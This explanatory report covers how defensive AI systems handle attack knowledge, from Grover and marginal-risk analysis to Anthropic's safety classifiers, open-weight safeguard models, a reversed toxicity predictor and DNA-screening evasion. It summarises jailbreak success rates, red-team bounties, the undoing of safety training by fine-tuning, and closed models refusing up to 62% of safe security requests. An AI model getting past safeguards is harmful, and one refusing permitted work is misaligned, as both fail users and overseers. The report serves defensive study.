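# Attack knowledge in defensive AI: how it is trained, documented and released

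## Why a defence has to know the attack

Defensive AI is the use of artificial intelligence to protect computers and people from deliberate harm. Some defensive systems search software for flaws, while others read what people type into a chatbot and stop dangerous requests. All of them depend on attack knowledge, meaning information about how attacks work. For example, a program cannot flag a malicious file without some record of what malicious files look like. Attack knowledge is dual-use, meaning it can be used for protection or harm, depending on who uses it and with what authority.

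### Terms from security and machine learning

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that could let someone break its security. An exploit is code or input that uses a vulnerability to break into or damage a system. A patch is a change to the software that removes the flaw, and it protects only the machines it is installed on. A proof of concept, the step between the flaw and the exploit, is a minimal demonstration that the flaw is real.

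*CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026), a test of how AI models handle security requests, illustrates these steps with a 2016 flaw in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. An analysis of the flaw explains that one routine handles errors badly and can write data outside its own memory. A proof of concept makes PHP crash under a memory-checking tool. A public exploit gives the attacker remote control of the server. Defenders routinely need the analysis and the proof of concept, since a maintainer who cannot reproduce a flaw can hardly tell whether the patch worked. They also have a harder job than attackers, because they have to find every serious weakness in a system and an attacker needs only one.

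An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model gives useful answers. A company with a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and lets customers send in requests. An open-weight model has published weights that anyone can download, run and alter.

Developers train most models to refuse dangerous requests. Many add a safety classifier, a separate AI model that reads requests or answers and blocks those it judges dangerous. A harmless request that the classifier blocks is a false positive. Jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards, remain common. According to the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a synthesis of research by an international group of experts, sophisticated attackers got past safeguards around half the time when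 they had ten attempts. A defensive agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step security work, such as finding flaws, writing patches or analysing an intrusion.

### Four places where attack knowledge sits

Attack knowledge can be in a system's training data, its weights, the rules people wrote for it, or its outputs. Different people could access the knowledge in each place, and the chances of taking it back vary considerably.

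Much of the training data is already public. Saebo and colleagues built their 430 test tasks from four existing collections, including Exploit-DB, an archive of working exploits, and Vulhub, a set of vulnerable programs packaged for practice. Anyone can read these collections, and it is too late to withdraw them. A developer's private records of attacks are available only to its staff and to anyone who steals them. The developer can still delete those records, but deleting them doesn't change a model that has already learned from them.

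Developers can remove the material before training. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), guidance from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, rates this as one of the most durable defences, because nobody can reactivate a capability that the model never learned. But it adds that a user can supply the missing information later, through a search tool or a document, and that the model may well be able to use it.

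Who can get a model's weights depends on whether the developer publishes them. The weights of a closed model are available to the developer's staff and to anyone who steals them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, knew of no confirmed public case of such theft as of December 2025, though they cite research suggesting that AI data centres might not withstand the most capable attackers. Once published, weights remain available to everyone. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which stops casual users, but a determined person will find a copy elsewhere.

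The safeguards also don't reliably survive publication. Tse and colleagues explain that a small number of harmful examples is enough to undo a model's safety training. Few people have the computing power and expertise to alter the largest models, but one skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and post the result for others to download.

Written rules and threat indicators are the oldest form of attack knowledge. A threat indicator is an identifying detail of a known attack, such as the address of a server that criminals use. Conventional security scanners rely largely on predefined signatures of this kind, and a safety classifier may start from a plain-language description of what it should block. If the rules ship with a product, every customer has them, including dishonest ones, whereas outsiders have to guess by trial and error at rules that stay on the developer's servers. A developer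 cannot recall a published rule but can replace it, and indicators stop being useful anyway when attackers change their methods.

Secrecy makes a security tool harder to understand and audit. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) points out that the tool's operators need to do both, but that the openness this requires also lets a malicious operator see which safeguards to remove.

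The newest worry is the output of defensive AI. Google's Big Sleep agent looks for zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws the software's maker does not yet know about. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic said that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of them in major operating systems and browsers, and it limited access to the model. A list of unpatched flaws is very concentrated attack knowledge. Whoever runs the agent gets the list first and can then share it with others. Nobody can recall the list once it is out, but unlike model weights, it loses its value as patches spread.

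Some outputs help an attacker more than others, and Saebo and colleagues tried to measure the difference. Three security experts graded proofs of concept from 1, which shows only that the flaw is reachable, to 4, which already achieves the attacker's aim or needs only trivial changes to do so. The researchers then asked two AI models to write full exploits with and without the proof of concept. Grade 3 proofs of concept raised one model's successes from 14 to 17 in 24 tasks, and the other's from 11 to 18. Grade 4 proofs of concept raised them from 15 and 21 in 27 tasks to 26 each. The grade 4 result is close to true by definition, since those demonstrations are already nearly exploits. The grade 3 result is more informative, though 24 tasks is a small sample. The weakest demonstrations gave no comparable help, which matters because a weak demonstration is often enough for defenders.

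### Grover, a generator that detected itself

The argument for releasing attack knowledge to help defenders is older than today's models. *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) describes Grover, a language model the team built to write fake news articles so they could learn how to detect them. Given a headline, a date and the name of a website, Grover wrote the story, and it could then invent an author and improve the headline. The team trained it on 120 gigabytes of news. Readers rated articles from propaganda sites as more trustworthy after Grover rewrote them, with the average score rising from 2.19 to 2.42 out of 3.

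The researchers then turned the model into a detector. They added a small component that labels an article as human or machine-written, trained it on 5,000 articles of each kind, and tested it on a balanced set, where guessing would score 50%. When the machine-written articles came from the largest Grover, a detector built from the largest Grover was right 91.6% of the time. The abstract rounds this to 92% and gives 73% for the best existing detectors, but in the detailed results the best other detector scored 70.1% against the same generator. The researchers concluded that Grover itself was the best defence against Grover's articles.

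A language model writes by ranking the possible next words by probability and picking one. Programmers usually cut off the unlikely words, so that the model picks only from the most likely ones, which together make up a share *p* of the probability. People do use unlikely words now and then. On the paper's simplified formula, the chance that a human text of *n* words stays entirely within the likely group is *p*ⁿ. With *p* at 0.9 and a length of 100 words, that is about 1 in 38,000. A text with no unlikely words therefore suggests that a machine wrote it, but a detector can pick this up only if it ranks words much as the generator does. To know the attack in this case, a defender had to know where the generator made its cut.

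The headline comparison overstates Grover's advantage because the models differed in size. The largest Grover had 1.5 billion weights, while the largest rival had about 355 million. A Grover of that smaller size scored 79.5% against the same generator, so at equal size the lead was about 9 points rather than 21. The detector also started from an earlier snapshot of the generator's training run, so the two models were closely related. Accuracy fell to between 71% and 80% whenever the generator was larger than the Grover detector, so a defender with a smaller model than the attacker's should not expect 92%.

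Zellers and colleagues nonetheless argued for release. They had spent about $10,000 collecting the data and about $25,000 training the largest model, which a real propagandist could afford. They reasoned that defenders would have little recourse if generators stayed private.

One of the team's experiments supports this better than the 92% figure does. When the detector had seen only a few articles from the attacker's own model, it did no better than chance. Adding articles from a weaker Grover to the training set raised accuracy to around 78%. The team gave the largest model to researchers first and made it public in September 2019, when other large language models were already out.

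Detectors of machine-written text have not sustained that early success. Grover also recognised news written by another generator of its day, the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-2, with 96% accuracy. But *Detecting Cross-Modal Inconsistency to Defend Against Neural Fake News* (2020) cites work from the year after Grover in which Grover and GPT-2 could not accurately detect machine-written product reviews. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that detectors of AI-generated content had only "a limited success rate".

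The main alternative is for the generator to put a hidden mark in its own output, but this works poorly for open-weight models. Tse and colleagues note that users who run such a model themselves can leave the mark out or train it away. The release of Grover gave defenders a detector that worked well on Grover and its close contemporaries, but much less well on later generators.

### Marginal risk

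By September 2019, part of the case for publishing Grover was that similar models were already available, so one more would do little harm. Researchers now use the term marginal risk for the harm a release adds beyond what attackers can already get. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a procedure for assessing it. The assessor first names the threat and the likely attackers, then describes the risk and the defences that exist without the model. The assessor then looks for evidence of added harm, asks how easily defenders could adapt, and states the assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against this procedure and found six incomplete.

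The marginal risk of open models can differ sharply between uses. Kapoor and colleagues judged it considerable for fake intimate images, because users could adapt the models to depict particular people. They judged it low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities, because attackers had long had tools for that and no evidence had surfaced of criminals succeeding with open models.

That second judgement dates from February 2024 and is now out of date. Happe and colleagues report that the first documented ransomware operation run entirely by a language model came in July 2026. In tests by Saebo and colleagues, three open-weight models rarely refused anything and succeeded on 59% to 64% of the risky tasks whose results the researchers could check. Kapoor and colleagues listed as an assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders,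 and this assumption needs to be revisited.

A deeper difficulty is the choice of baseline. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that developers variously compare a new model with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or competitors' models. For example, version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's safety framework lets the company cite marginal risk relative to competitors when it justifies a deployment, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

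If every developer compares its model's risk with that of the latest rival, total risk can climb even though each release looks harmless. For example, if each release added 5% to the risk left by the one before, ten releases would raise the risk by 63%. Marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds to what already exists, is still a better test than whether a model holds dangerous knowledge at all, since libraries hold such knowledge too. But an estimate of marginal risk means little without its baseline and date.

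### Three decisions

Anyone who builds a defensive system has to decide how to train it, what to document and whom to release it to.

In training, the developer chooses how much attack material to include and where the system should draw the line between helping and refusing. Current models draw this line badly, partly because it is hard for people too. Of the seven closed models that Saebo and colleagues tested, five refused every risky request but also refused between 28% and 62% of the safe ones. The other two complied with some risky requests and were poor at telling high-risk proofs of concept from low-risk ones. When two of the study's experts graded the same proof of concept, they chose the same grade only 52.5% of the time and agreed on whether it was safe or risky 82.4% of the time. A classifier trained on such labels will reproduce some of that disagreement.

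Documentation covers the rules a system follows, the tests it has passed and the flaws it has found. Security researchers have argued for decades over whether to publish flaws at once, so that makers have to act, or to tell the maker privately first. They have also argued about teaching attack techniques to students. The writers Happe and colleagues cite on that question accept the teaching as necessary, with supervision and codes of conduct. Even well-meant documentation can help attackers as well as defenders. The Grover paper included the range of settings at which its fake articles were hardest to detect, a finding of equal interest to detector designers and forgers.

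Release is the hardest decision to reverse, because a developer can open up a closed model later but cannot recall weights it has already published. This favours starting with narrow access. Z.AI did so with GLM-5.3, which selected security partners tested in controlled settings before the company widened access and finally published the weights. Vetted access, in which a developer releases a model or dataset only to users whose identity and purpose it has checked, can also be permanent. It keeps out some attackers, but also any defender who fails the check or never hears of the programme. Its merit therefore depends partly on the offense-defense balance, meaning whether the knowledge helps attackers or defenders more.

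## Training safety classifiers from written rules: Anthropic's constitutional and nuclear classifiers

Anthropic runs closed safety classifiers on its Claude models but has published much of how it makes them. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers from a constitution, a set of plain-language rules about what a model may and may not discuss. They focused on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and above all on universal jailbreaks, which get past a model's safeguards on nearly every question in a field. Someone trying to build one of these weapons needs many detailed answers, so a jailbreak that works on only one question is much less useful.

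### From written rules to a working filter

The team began with two lists of rules. For chemical weapons, the forbidden list names broad activities such as acquiring, producing and delivering the most tightly controlled chemicals. The permitted list is much longer and includes cooking, cleaning products and fireworks. It also includes crimes unrelated to chemistry, such as counterfeiting money, because this classifier screens only for chemical weapons. Examples generated from the permitted list helped the classifier distinguish harmless chemistry from harmful chemistry and improved its robustness by more than 40%.

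Sharma and colleagues printed both lists in full. The lists contain little attack knowledge, since they cover the stages of a weapons programme but no methods.

In the next step, the team used a "helpful-only" model, which Anthropic had trained to answer questions without refusing any, to write questions covering every rule. The same model then wrote harmful and harmless answers, and another model filtered out any refusals. This produced a large collection of synthetic examples, including answers that no customer should see. The dangerous knowledge in those answers came from the helpful-only model's weights, not from the rules. Anthropic released neither the collection nor the model that wrote it.

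The team then varied the examples by translating and paraphrasing them, and by rewriting some in the style of known jailbreaks. For an early prototype, they also had a model invent new attacks from descriptions of old ones. They dropped this material from a later version because its supposedly harmless examples were too close to the forbidden ones. The attack knowledge at this stage concerns how to defeat safeguards rather than how to make weapons. Sharma and colleagues named the general kinds of variation but left out certain details "to preserve system security".

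The team trained two classifiers on these examples, one for the user's request and one for the model's answer. As the answer appears to the user, the second classifier estimates after each token (a word or part of a word) the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and it stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. The team checked 10,000 answers to attempted jailbreaks and found that 117 had revealed harmful material before the classifier stopped them.

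The trained classifiers encode the boundary between permitted and forbidden content in their weights, which stay on Anthropic's servers. Sharma and colleagues preferred classifiers to filtering dangerous material out of a model's training data because they considered filtering less flexible. When a new threat appears, the developer can amend the rules, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers.

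### Results of the first version

Sharma and colleagues first tested the prototype by red teaming, in which people try to break a system so that its makers can learn from the failures. They offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that would extract answers to ten forbidden questions. About 183 people actively took part, working an estimated 3,000 hours or more in total. No single submission answered all ten questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, so Anthropic could not have sold the system that was tested.

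The team then built a more practical version for chemical weapons and ran automated tests on it. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a summary for general readers, reports that 86% of 10,000 synthetic jailbreak attempts succeeded against Claude without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. The classifiers raised computing costs by 23.7%. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant.

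These attacks came from the defenders, who can only test for what they have thought of. In February 2025, Anthropic ran a more demanding public trial, putting a guarded version of Claude online for a week with eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 people who got past at least one question spent roughly 3,700 hours on it. No one got through all eight in the first five days. Four participants then did, one of them with what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak.

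Sharma and colleagues argued that a filter can be worth having even if someone eventually breaks it. They used a simple model of a weapons project with 50 steps, all of which must succeed. They assumed that a person using an unguarded model has a 95% chance of completing each step. Based on their best red teamer's results, they assumed that an attacker facing the classifiers gets full detail on 60% of the steps and partial detail on the rest, and that partial detail gives a 50% chance of success. The chance of completing a step is then 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.77. Over 50 steps, the chance of finishing the project falls by a factor of (0.95 / 0.77)⁵⁰, or about 36,000. They reported the reduction as five orders of magnitude.

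That number depends on the assumption that the attacker gets one try at each step. As the team acknowledged, real attackers can notice a failure and ask again. The model supports the claim that incomplete answers hurt long projects more than short ones, but it can't be used to estimate how much safer the world is.

### The two-stage version of January 2026

The first design judged requests and answers separately, which contributed to weaknesses found in further testing. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the answer together with the request. The new classifier was harder to fool but took 50% more compute to run.

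A two-stage design reduces the amount of computation needed. A lightweight check screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a more accurate classifier that requires more computation. The first check can produce false positives fairly often because they send harmless conversations for a second look instead of blocking them.

The first stage of the final system is a linear probe, which scores harmfulness by taking a weighted sum of the internal numbers Claude computes as it reads and writes. Because Claude computes those numbers anyway, the probe adds almost no computation. It sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which combined the probe's score with a separate classifier's to reach a verdict. A stolen probe would be of little use on its own because it works only on the internal numbers of the model it was trained for.

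Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems:

| System | Computing cost, relative to the first design | High-risk jailbreaks found | Red-team attempts | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First design, rebuilt | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for request and answer | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without a probe | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with a probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

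A jailbreak counts as high-risk here if it got answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's on more than five of eight questions. The reduction in compute is large and plausible. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds roughly 1% to the compute needed to run the model.

The gain in robustness over the first design is less certain, because it depends on a single high-risk jailbreak found in the final system. At the first design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, but one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The final system may well be the strongest of the four, but 1,736 hours of red teaming were not enough to establish that.

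Anthropic also reports that refusals fell 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The rebuilt first design had already achieved most of that drop, refusing 0.073% of live traffic. Both intermediate systems refused less than the final one.

No participant in the reward programme found a universal jailbreak for the final system or for the two-stage system without a probe. Expert red teamers working outside the programme later found some for the two-stage system without a probe, using substantial effort and automated tools, according to a footnote in the paper. A well-equipped group of attackers could presumably make a similar effort, so the reward programme is better evidence about casual attackers than about determined ones.

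The paper gives examples of attacks that had worked against the first design. Anthropic published them together with a design meant to stop them, much as security researchers often withhold details of a flaw until a patch exists. Developers who had copied the first design learned of its weaknesses at the same time as everyone else.

### The nuclear classifier

A company can write reasonable rules about chemical weapons from public treaties, but rules about nuclear weapons are harder to write because governments classify much of what a good rule would need to mention. In April 2024 Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency responsible for the country's nuclear stockpile. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported on the early stage, in which the agency tested whether Claude would reveal sensitive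 information.

After a year of this testing, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of nuclear risk indicators, which are signs that help distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from ordinary ones about nuclear power, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a classification level that let it share the indicators with Anthropic's staff without disclosing its secrets. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and has described the process publicly without publishing the indicators.

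Anthropic and the NNSA still had to check that the classifier worked, but the NNSA couldn't share classified information and Anthropic couldn't share its users' conversations, so they used synthetic data. Anthropic used example prompts from the agency to generate new ones, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. It ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked whether the labels were right. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the test.

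Anthropic reported that the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful test prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. According to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025), the announcement came on 21 August 2025, when the classifier was already running on a limited share of Claude's traffic.

The absence of false positives is weaker evidence than it seems, because the test included few harmless prompts. If the classifier missed 5.2% of harmful prompts and made no other mistakes, an overall error rate of 3.8% means that about 73% of the roughly 300 prompts were harmful, leaving around 80 harmless ones. A classifier that wrongly flags 3 or 4 of every 100 harmless prompts would still flag none of 80 about one time in twenty. The test conditions also favored the classifier, since the prompts were based on the agency's own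 examples and Anthropic refined the classifier between rounds.

In live use, when events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier wrongly flagged conversations that only discussed the news. Anthropic then caught these mistakes by summarising several flagged conversations together, which gave enough context to clear them. The classifier also flagged prompts from Anthropic's own red teamers, who did not know it was running. Anthropic gave no detection or error rates for live traffic.

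Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has a more basic objection. The institute's *Anthropic has a plan* reports that she calls Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help build a nuclear weapon "security theater", because a model that never had access to nuclear secrets cannot reveal them. This is a fair challenge to the classifier's value, and Anthropic cannot answer it by citing a detection rate. The best answer would be evidence that an unguarded model gives real help by collecting and explaining public material. The NNSA may have such evidence from its year of testing, but Anthropic's announcement did not include any. A classifier could still help identify people seeking a weapon, even if the model can tell them little.

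### Why rare threats produce many false alarms

When harmful requests are rare, even a very accurate classifier blocks mostly harmless ones. No developer has published the true rate of harmful requests, but suppose for illustration that 1 in 10,000 is harmful, and that a classifier blocks 95% of harmful requests and 0.4% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it would block 95 of the 100 harmful ones and about 4,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones, or about 42 harmless requests for each harmful one.

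If *h* is the share of requests that are harmful, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate, the number of harmless requests blocked for each harmful one blocked is *f*(1 − *h*) / (*dh*). In this example, perfect detection would reduce the ratio only from 42 to 40, while halving the false positive rate would reduce it to 21. At a false positive rate of 0.05%, close to what Cunningham and colleagues reported for all refusals, the ratio would be about 5. This explains why so much of the work on these classifiers has gone into harmless examples and second checks.

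Some users are also blocked much more often than the average. Sharma and colleagues found that the practical version of their first design blocked 1.5% of harmless questions from a general chemistry test, but 26% of those from a graduate-level test. Chemists who work on detection and treatment are among those who ask such advanced questions. Security researchers have the same problem with classifiers for hacking requests, such as those on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

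The harm from a false positive depends on how the system responds to it. If the system only flags conversations for review, as the nuclear classifier did, 42 false alarms for each real case might be an acceptable workload, but that is a lot if each alarm stops somebody's work.

### Classifiers that read the policy at run time

Anthropic's classifiers learn their rules in training. The alternative is to give a general model the rules each time it judges something. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced two open-weight models of this kind. The operator supplies a written policy and a piece of content, and the model returns a verdict with its reasoning. For instance, a gaming forum could supply a policy on cheating, and a review site could supply one on fake reviews. Either could change its policy in minutes, whereas a classifier that learned its rules in training would have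 to be retrained.

Having a classifier read a written policy moves some of the attack knowledge out of the weights and into a document that the operator controls and can keep private. The classifier still depends on what its underlying model knows about the hazard. For example, a rule against discussing the ingredients of a nerve agent works only if the model can recognise those ingredients. The operator could list them in the policy, but the policy would then be dangerous itself.

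OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) states that the company trained the safeguard models without additional biological or cybersecurity data, so its case for releasing their weights relied on earlier tests of the open models underneath. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes those tests, in which OpenAI acted as an attacker and retrained the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. On most of the biological tests, at least one existing open model came close to matching the retrained model's result without such retraining. This is an argument about marginal risk compared with other open models, so it depends on what those models could do in August 2025.

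The flexibility reduces accuracy. OpenAI gave its models several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if every verdict was right. The larger open model was correct 46.3% of the time, compared with 32.5% for the model it was built from and 52.2% for a similar tool that OpenAI keeps private. OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better, and that reading a policy each time is slow. In its own products, OpenAI often uses small classifiers to select the content that needs a closer look, but this kind of reasoning has still taken up to 16% of all computing in some launches.

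Sharma and colleagues found a similar gap in their chemical weapons tests, where their trained classifiers stopped more jailbreaks, refused less and cost less than a larger Claude model working from written instructions. Unlike OpenAI's model, the Claude model had no special training in applying policies, so the comparison did not test the best policy-reading classifier.

Open-weight classifiers can also have built-in rules. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), from the company Astroware and an Indian university, applies Anthropic's published method to two small open-weight classifiers. The developers wrote 46 policies with 2,940 subcategories. For each harmful subcategory, they generated harmless examples on the same topic and with similar vocabulary, so that the classifier would learn to detect intent instead of alarming words. HaloGuard classifies only requests, so its training examples did not need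 to include dangerous answers. Training the smaller model took eight hours on two high-end chips. By publishing its method, Anthropic thus helped other defenders without giving them any of its data.

On seven English-language tests, the smaller HaloGuard missed 9.5% of harmful requests and blocked 4.3% of harmless ones. In a separate multilingual evaluation, it blocked 68.5% of harmless requests in Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and related South Asian languages, and 62.7% in Southeast Asian languages. The developers attribute these high rates to a shortage of harmful training examples in these languages, partly because the models they used for translation refused some of them. Their own breakdown casts doubt on this explanation, because the Chinese, Japanese and Korean data had an even smaller share of harmful examples, yet HaloGuard blocked harmless requests in those languages only a third as often.

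### What a public classifier gives to each side

A public classifier lets defenders with little money screen content on their own machines, without sending users' messages to another company. They can also test it in their own languages. A site in Chennai, for example, could find out this way that HaloGuard was unusable there. ROOST, a non-profit that worked with OpenAI on the release, adds in *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* that a model which explains its verdicts makes moderation more transparent. However, OpenAI warns that these explanations can include invented content or depart from the policy.

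A downloadable classifier mostly gives attackers a way to practise. It recognises dangerous material but doesn't produce it, so it gives away much less than a model that answers questions. But anyone who downloads it can test disguised requests against it as often as they like without being noticed. Anthropic said that participants in its public trial had an advantage over real attackers because they got instant feedback on their attempts and the classifier stayed the same all week. In normal use, the company could have investigated people who repeatedly triggered the classifier, and updated it. A downloaded copy stays the same for as long as attackers want to test it, and what they learn may work on the sites that use the classifier.

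ROOST presents the permanence of the release as a benefit, saying the technology "can never be withdrawn or rolled back", but the same is true of its flaws. A classifier that reads the operator's policy limits the damage from those flaws somewhat, because attackers can copy its weights but not the policy. HaloGuard's rules are in its weights, so an attacker can probe them directly.

The case for openness is therefore strongest for everyday moderation, where rules differ from site to site and a missed post does limited harm. For weapons, where one universal jailbreak could matter a great deal, there is more reason to publish the method but keep the weights and examples private. Outsiders must then take much of the developer's evidence on trust, though they can still attack a private classifier from outside, as the research organisation FAR.AI did for its *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It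 tested leading models with widely available jailbreaks, covering hacking and weapons such as chemical and biological ones. Some systems resisted every family of jailbreak it tried, while others had numerous weaknesses.

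## Two cases from biology and chemistry: a toxicity predictor and DNA-order screening

Anthropic could keep its dangerous training examples private because it had made them for its own product. Scientists who publish in journals have less freedom, since reviewers expect enough detail for others to check the work. Two groups studying misuse in chemistry and biology faced this problem, one in 2022 and the other in 2025.

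### A toxicity predictor run in reverse

Drug companies use AI to propose new molecules and predict which would be poisonous. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a company in North Carolina, had a program that did both. It added points to a molecule's score for a useful effect on the body and subtracted points for predicted toxicity. The toxicity predictor was defensive in a simple sense, because it was meant to keep harmful compounds away from patients.

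Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss federal institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, invited the company to a 2021 conference to speak about how someone could misuse this technology. The idea "had never previously struck us", according to *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, a set of slides by the company's chief executive, Ekins, that reprints the opening of the resulting paper. The staff had not thought about misuse even when working on Ebola and neurotoxins. For the talk, they reversed part of the scoring so that the program rewarded toxicity instead of penalizing it.

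In less than six hours on the company's own server, the program produced 40,000 molecules that met the team's threshold. Some were known chemical warfare agents. Many others were new, and the model predicted that they would be more toxic than the known ones. Leaving the known agents out of the training data did not prevent the program from generating them.

Fabio Urbina, Ekins and two co-authors published the result in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2022. An announcement from King's College London, co-author Filippa Lentzos's university, presented the result as a "wake-up call" for companies that use AI to discover drugs (*Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons*, 2022).

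The authors left the details of their approach out of the paper but made them available to the peer reviewers. Spiez reviewed and approved the text before the authors submitted it, and the journal's editor and reviewers then cut more. According to Ekins, publication took five months and happened by accident, before anyone had told the authors. Spiez had the right expertise but was not independent, since it had invited the talk and employed one of the authors.

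Most of the official interest came afterwards. Ekins lists contact with White House staff in March 2022, a telephone call with the FBI, and a talk in June to the Australia Group, whose member countries coordinate export controls on chemical and biological materials. It is hard to say whom the company should have warned first, because no single maker could have fixed the problem the way a software maker can fix a faulty program. A toxicity score can guide a search toward toxic molecules as well as away from them.

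The company promised to restrict access to its future models. Ekins and the same co-authors later published ten recommendations, including waiting lists for new users, human oversight and more ethics training for computing students. *When All Research Is Dual Use*, in Issues in Science and Technology, takes the case as evidence that good intentions and better training are not enough to govern such research. In the slides, Ekins credits the paper with getting more people to discuss dual use, but then asks "should it have even happened?" and advises researchers to weigh the benefits and risks before they start.

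### From a list of candidates to a weapon

The paper led to headlines about AI inventing thousands of poisons in an afternoon. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) accepted the experiment but thought the alarm was unwarranted, because anyone who designs drugs by computer already knows that a model built to minimise toxicity can also maximise it, and the tools for doing so had existed for years.

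On this view, most of the difficulty comes later. No model reliably predicts whether a molecule can be made at a reasonable cost. Many promising drug candidates fail in testing, and there is little reason to expect candidate poisons to do better. A weapon also needs physical properties that a toxicity score does not measure. A government willing to break the ban on chemical weapons could also use agents that already exist.

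These are good reasons to discount the figure of 40,000. It counts predictions made entirely on a computer, and nobody knows how many of the molecules would be as toxic as predicted or could be made at all. The objections are weaker against the paper's narrower claim that designing candidates takes little time or money, and von Csefalvay accepts that claim.

The remaining disagreement is about policy. Von Csefalvay feared that publicity would lead to rules that hamper ordinary chemists without stopping a determined state or a well-funded group. That may be right, but it leaves open how the rules would affect weaker groups. If the tools and the idea were already common, the paper added little risk, and withholding its details can't have prevented much harm.

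### Testing the software that screens DNA orders

The second case is DNA-order screening, a checkpoint between designing a protein on a computer and physically producing it. A few proteins are potent toxins. A laboratory that wants to study a protein can order the DNA that encodes it from a synthesis company, which makes the DNA and ships it. Microsoft Research's *The Paraphrase Project* explains that before the company makes the DNA, screening software compares the order with known sequences from toxins and pathogens. Companies also check who the customer is.

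The software relies mainly on similarity, which is a weakness if someone can change a protein's sequence without changing what the protein does. In 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, asked the protein engineer Bruce Wittmann whether open-source AI design tools could do this. Working only on computers, they generated thousands of versions of one well-known toxin. Two large DNA companies, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, ran the versions through their screening software, which failed to detect them.

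In the larger study that followed, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues tested four screening tools on redesigned versions of 72 proteins. Members of the team said in a Microsoft Research podcast that 62 of these were toxins, mostly under export control, and ten were viral proteins. The team generated between a few hundred and a couple of thousand variants of each protein, or roughly 70,000 in total.

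The team used software to predict the shape of each protein variant, since shape largely determines what a protein does. It did not make the proteins to see whether they worked. Variants whose predicted shape was reliable and close to the original's mattered most, because they were the most likely to remain harmful.

Before the patch, the four tools differed greatly in how many of these variants they flagged, and in some cases they flagged almost none. After the developers updated the software, the tools detected an average of 97% of the variants most likely to work, according to Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues in *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, the December 2024 preprint of the study. The patched tools therefore still missed about 3% of these variants on average, and the weakest tool may have missed more.

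### How much protection the patch gives

The reservations about the toxicity study apply here too. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on strengthening biosecurity screening*, Natalio Krasnogor, a professor of computing science and synthetic biology at Newcastle University, considered the risk serious. But he added that turning a computer-generated sequence into a useful amount of working toxin takes expertise, equipment, time and money, and that many of the designs might be impractical to make.

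Later evidence is mostly reassuring. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) cite laboratory work on harmless proteins suggesting that the design tools tested may not be good enough to make a protein that still works and differs enough to escape the patched software. They also gave the four patched tools a harder test. Two coped without further changes. Of the other two, one missed too many hazardous sequences and one flagged too many harmless ones, but upgraded versions of both did better.

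Wittmann and colleagues nonetheless expect similarity-based screening to become less effective as the design tools improve. The obvious replacement is software that predicts what a sequence does, but none was ready for operational use in July 2026. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, a co-author of the study, told Microsoft Research that the test should be repeated about every six months. The design tools it used were already two years old when the study appeared in *Science*.

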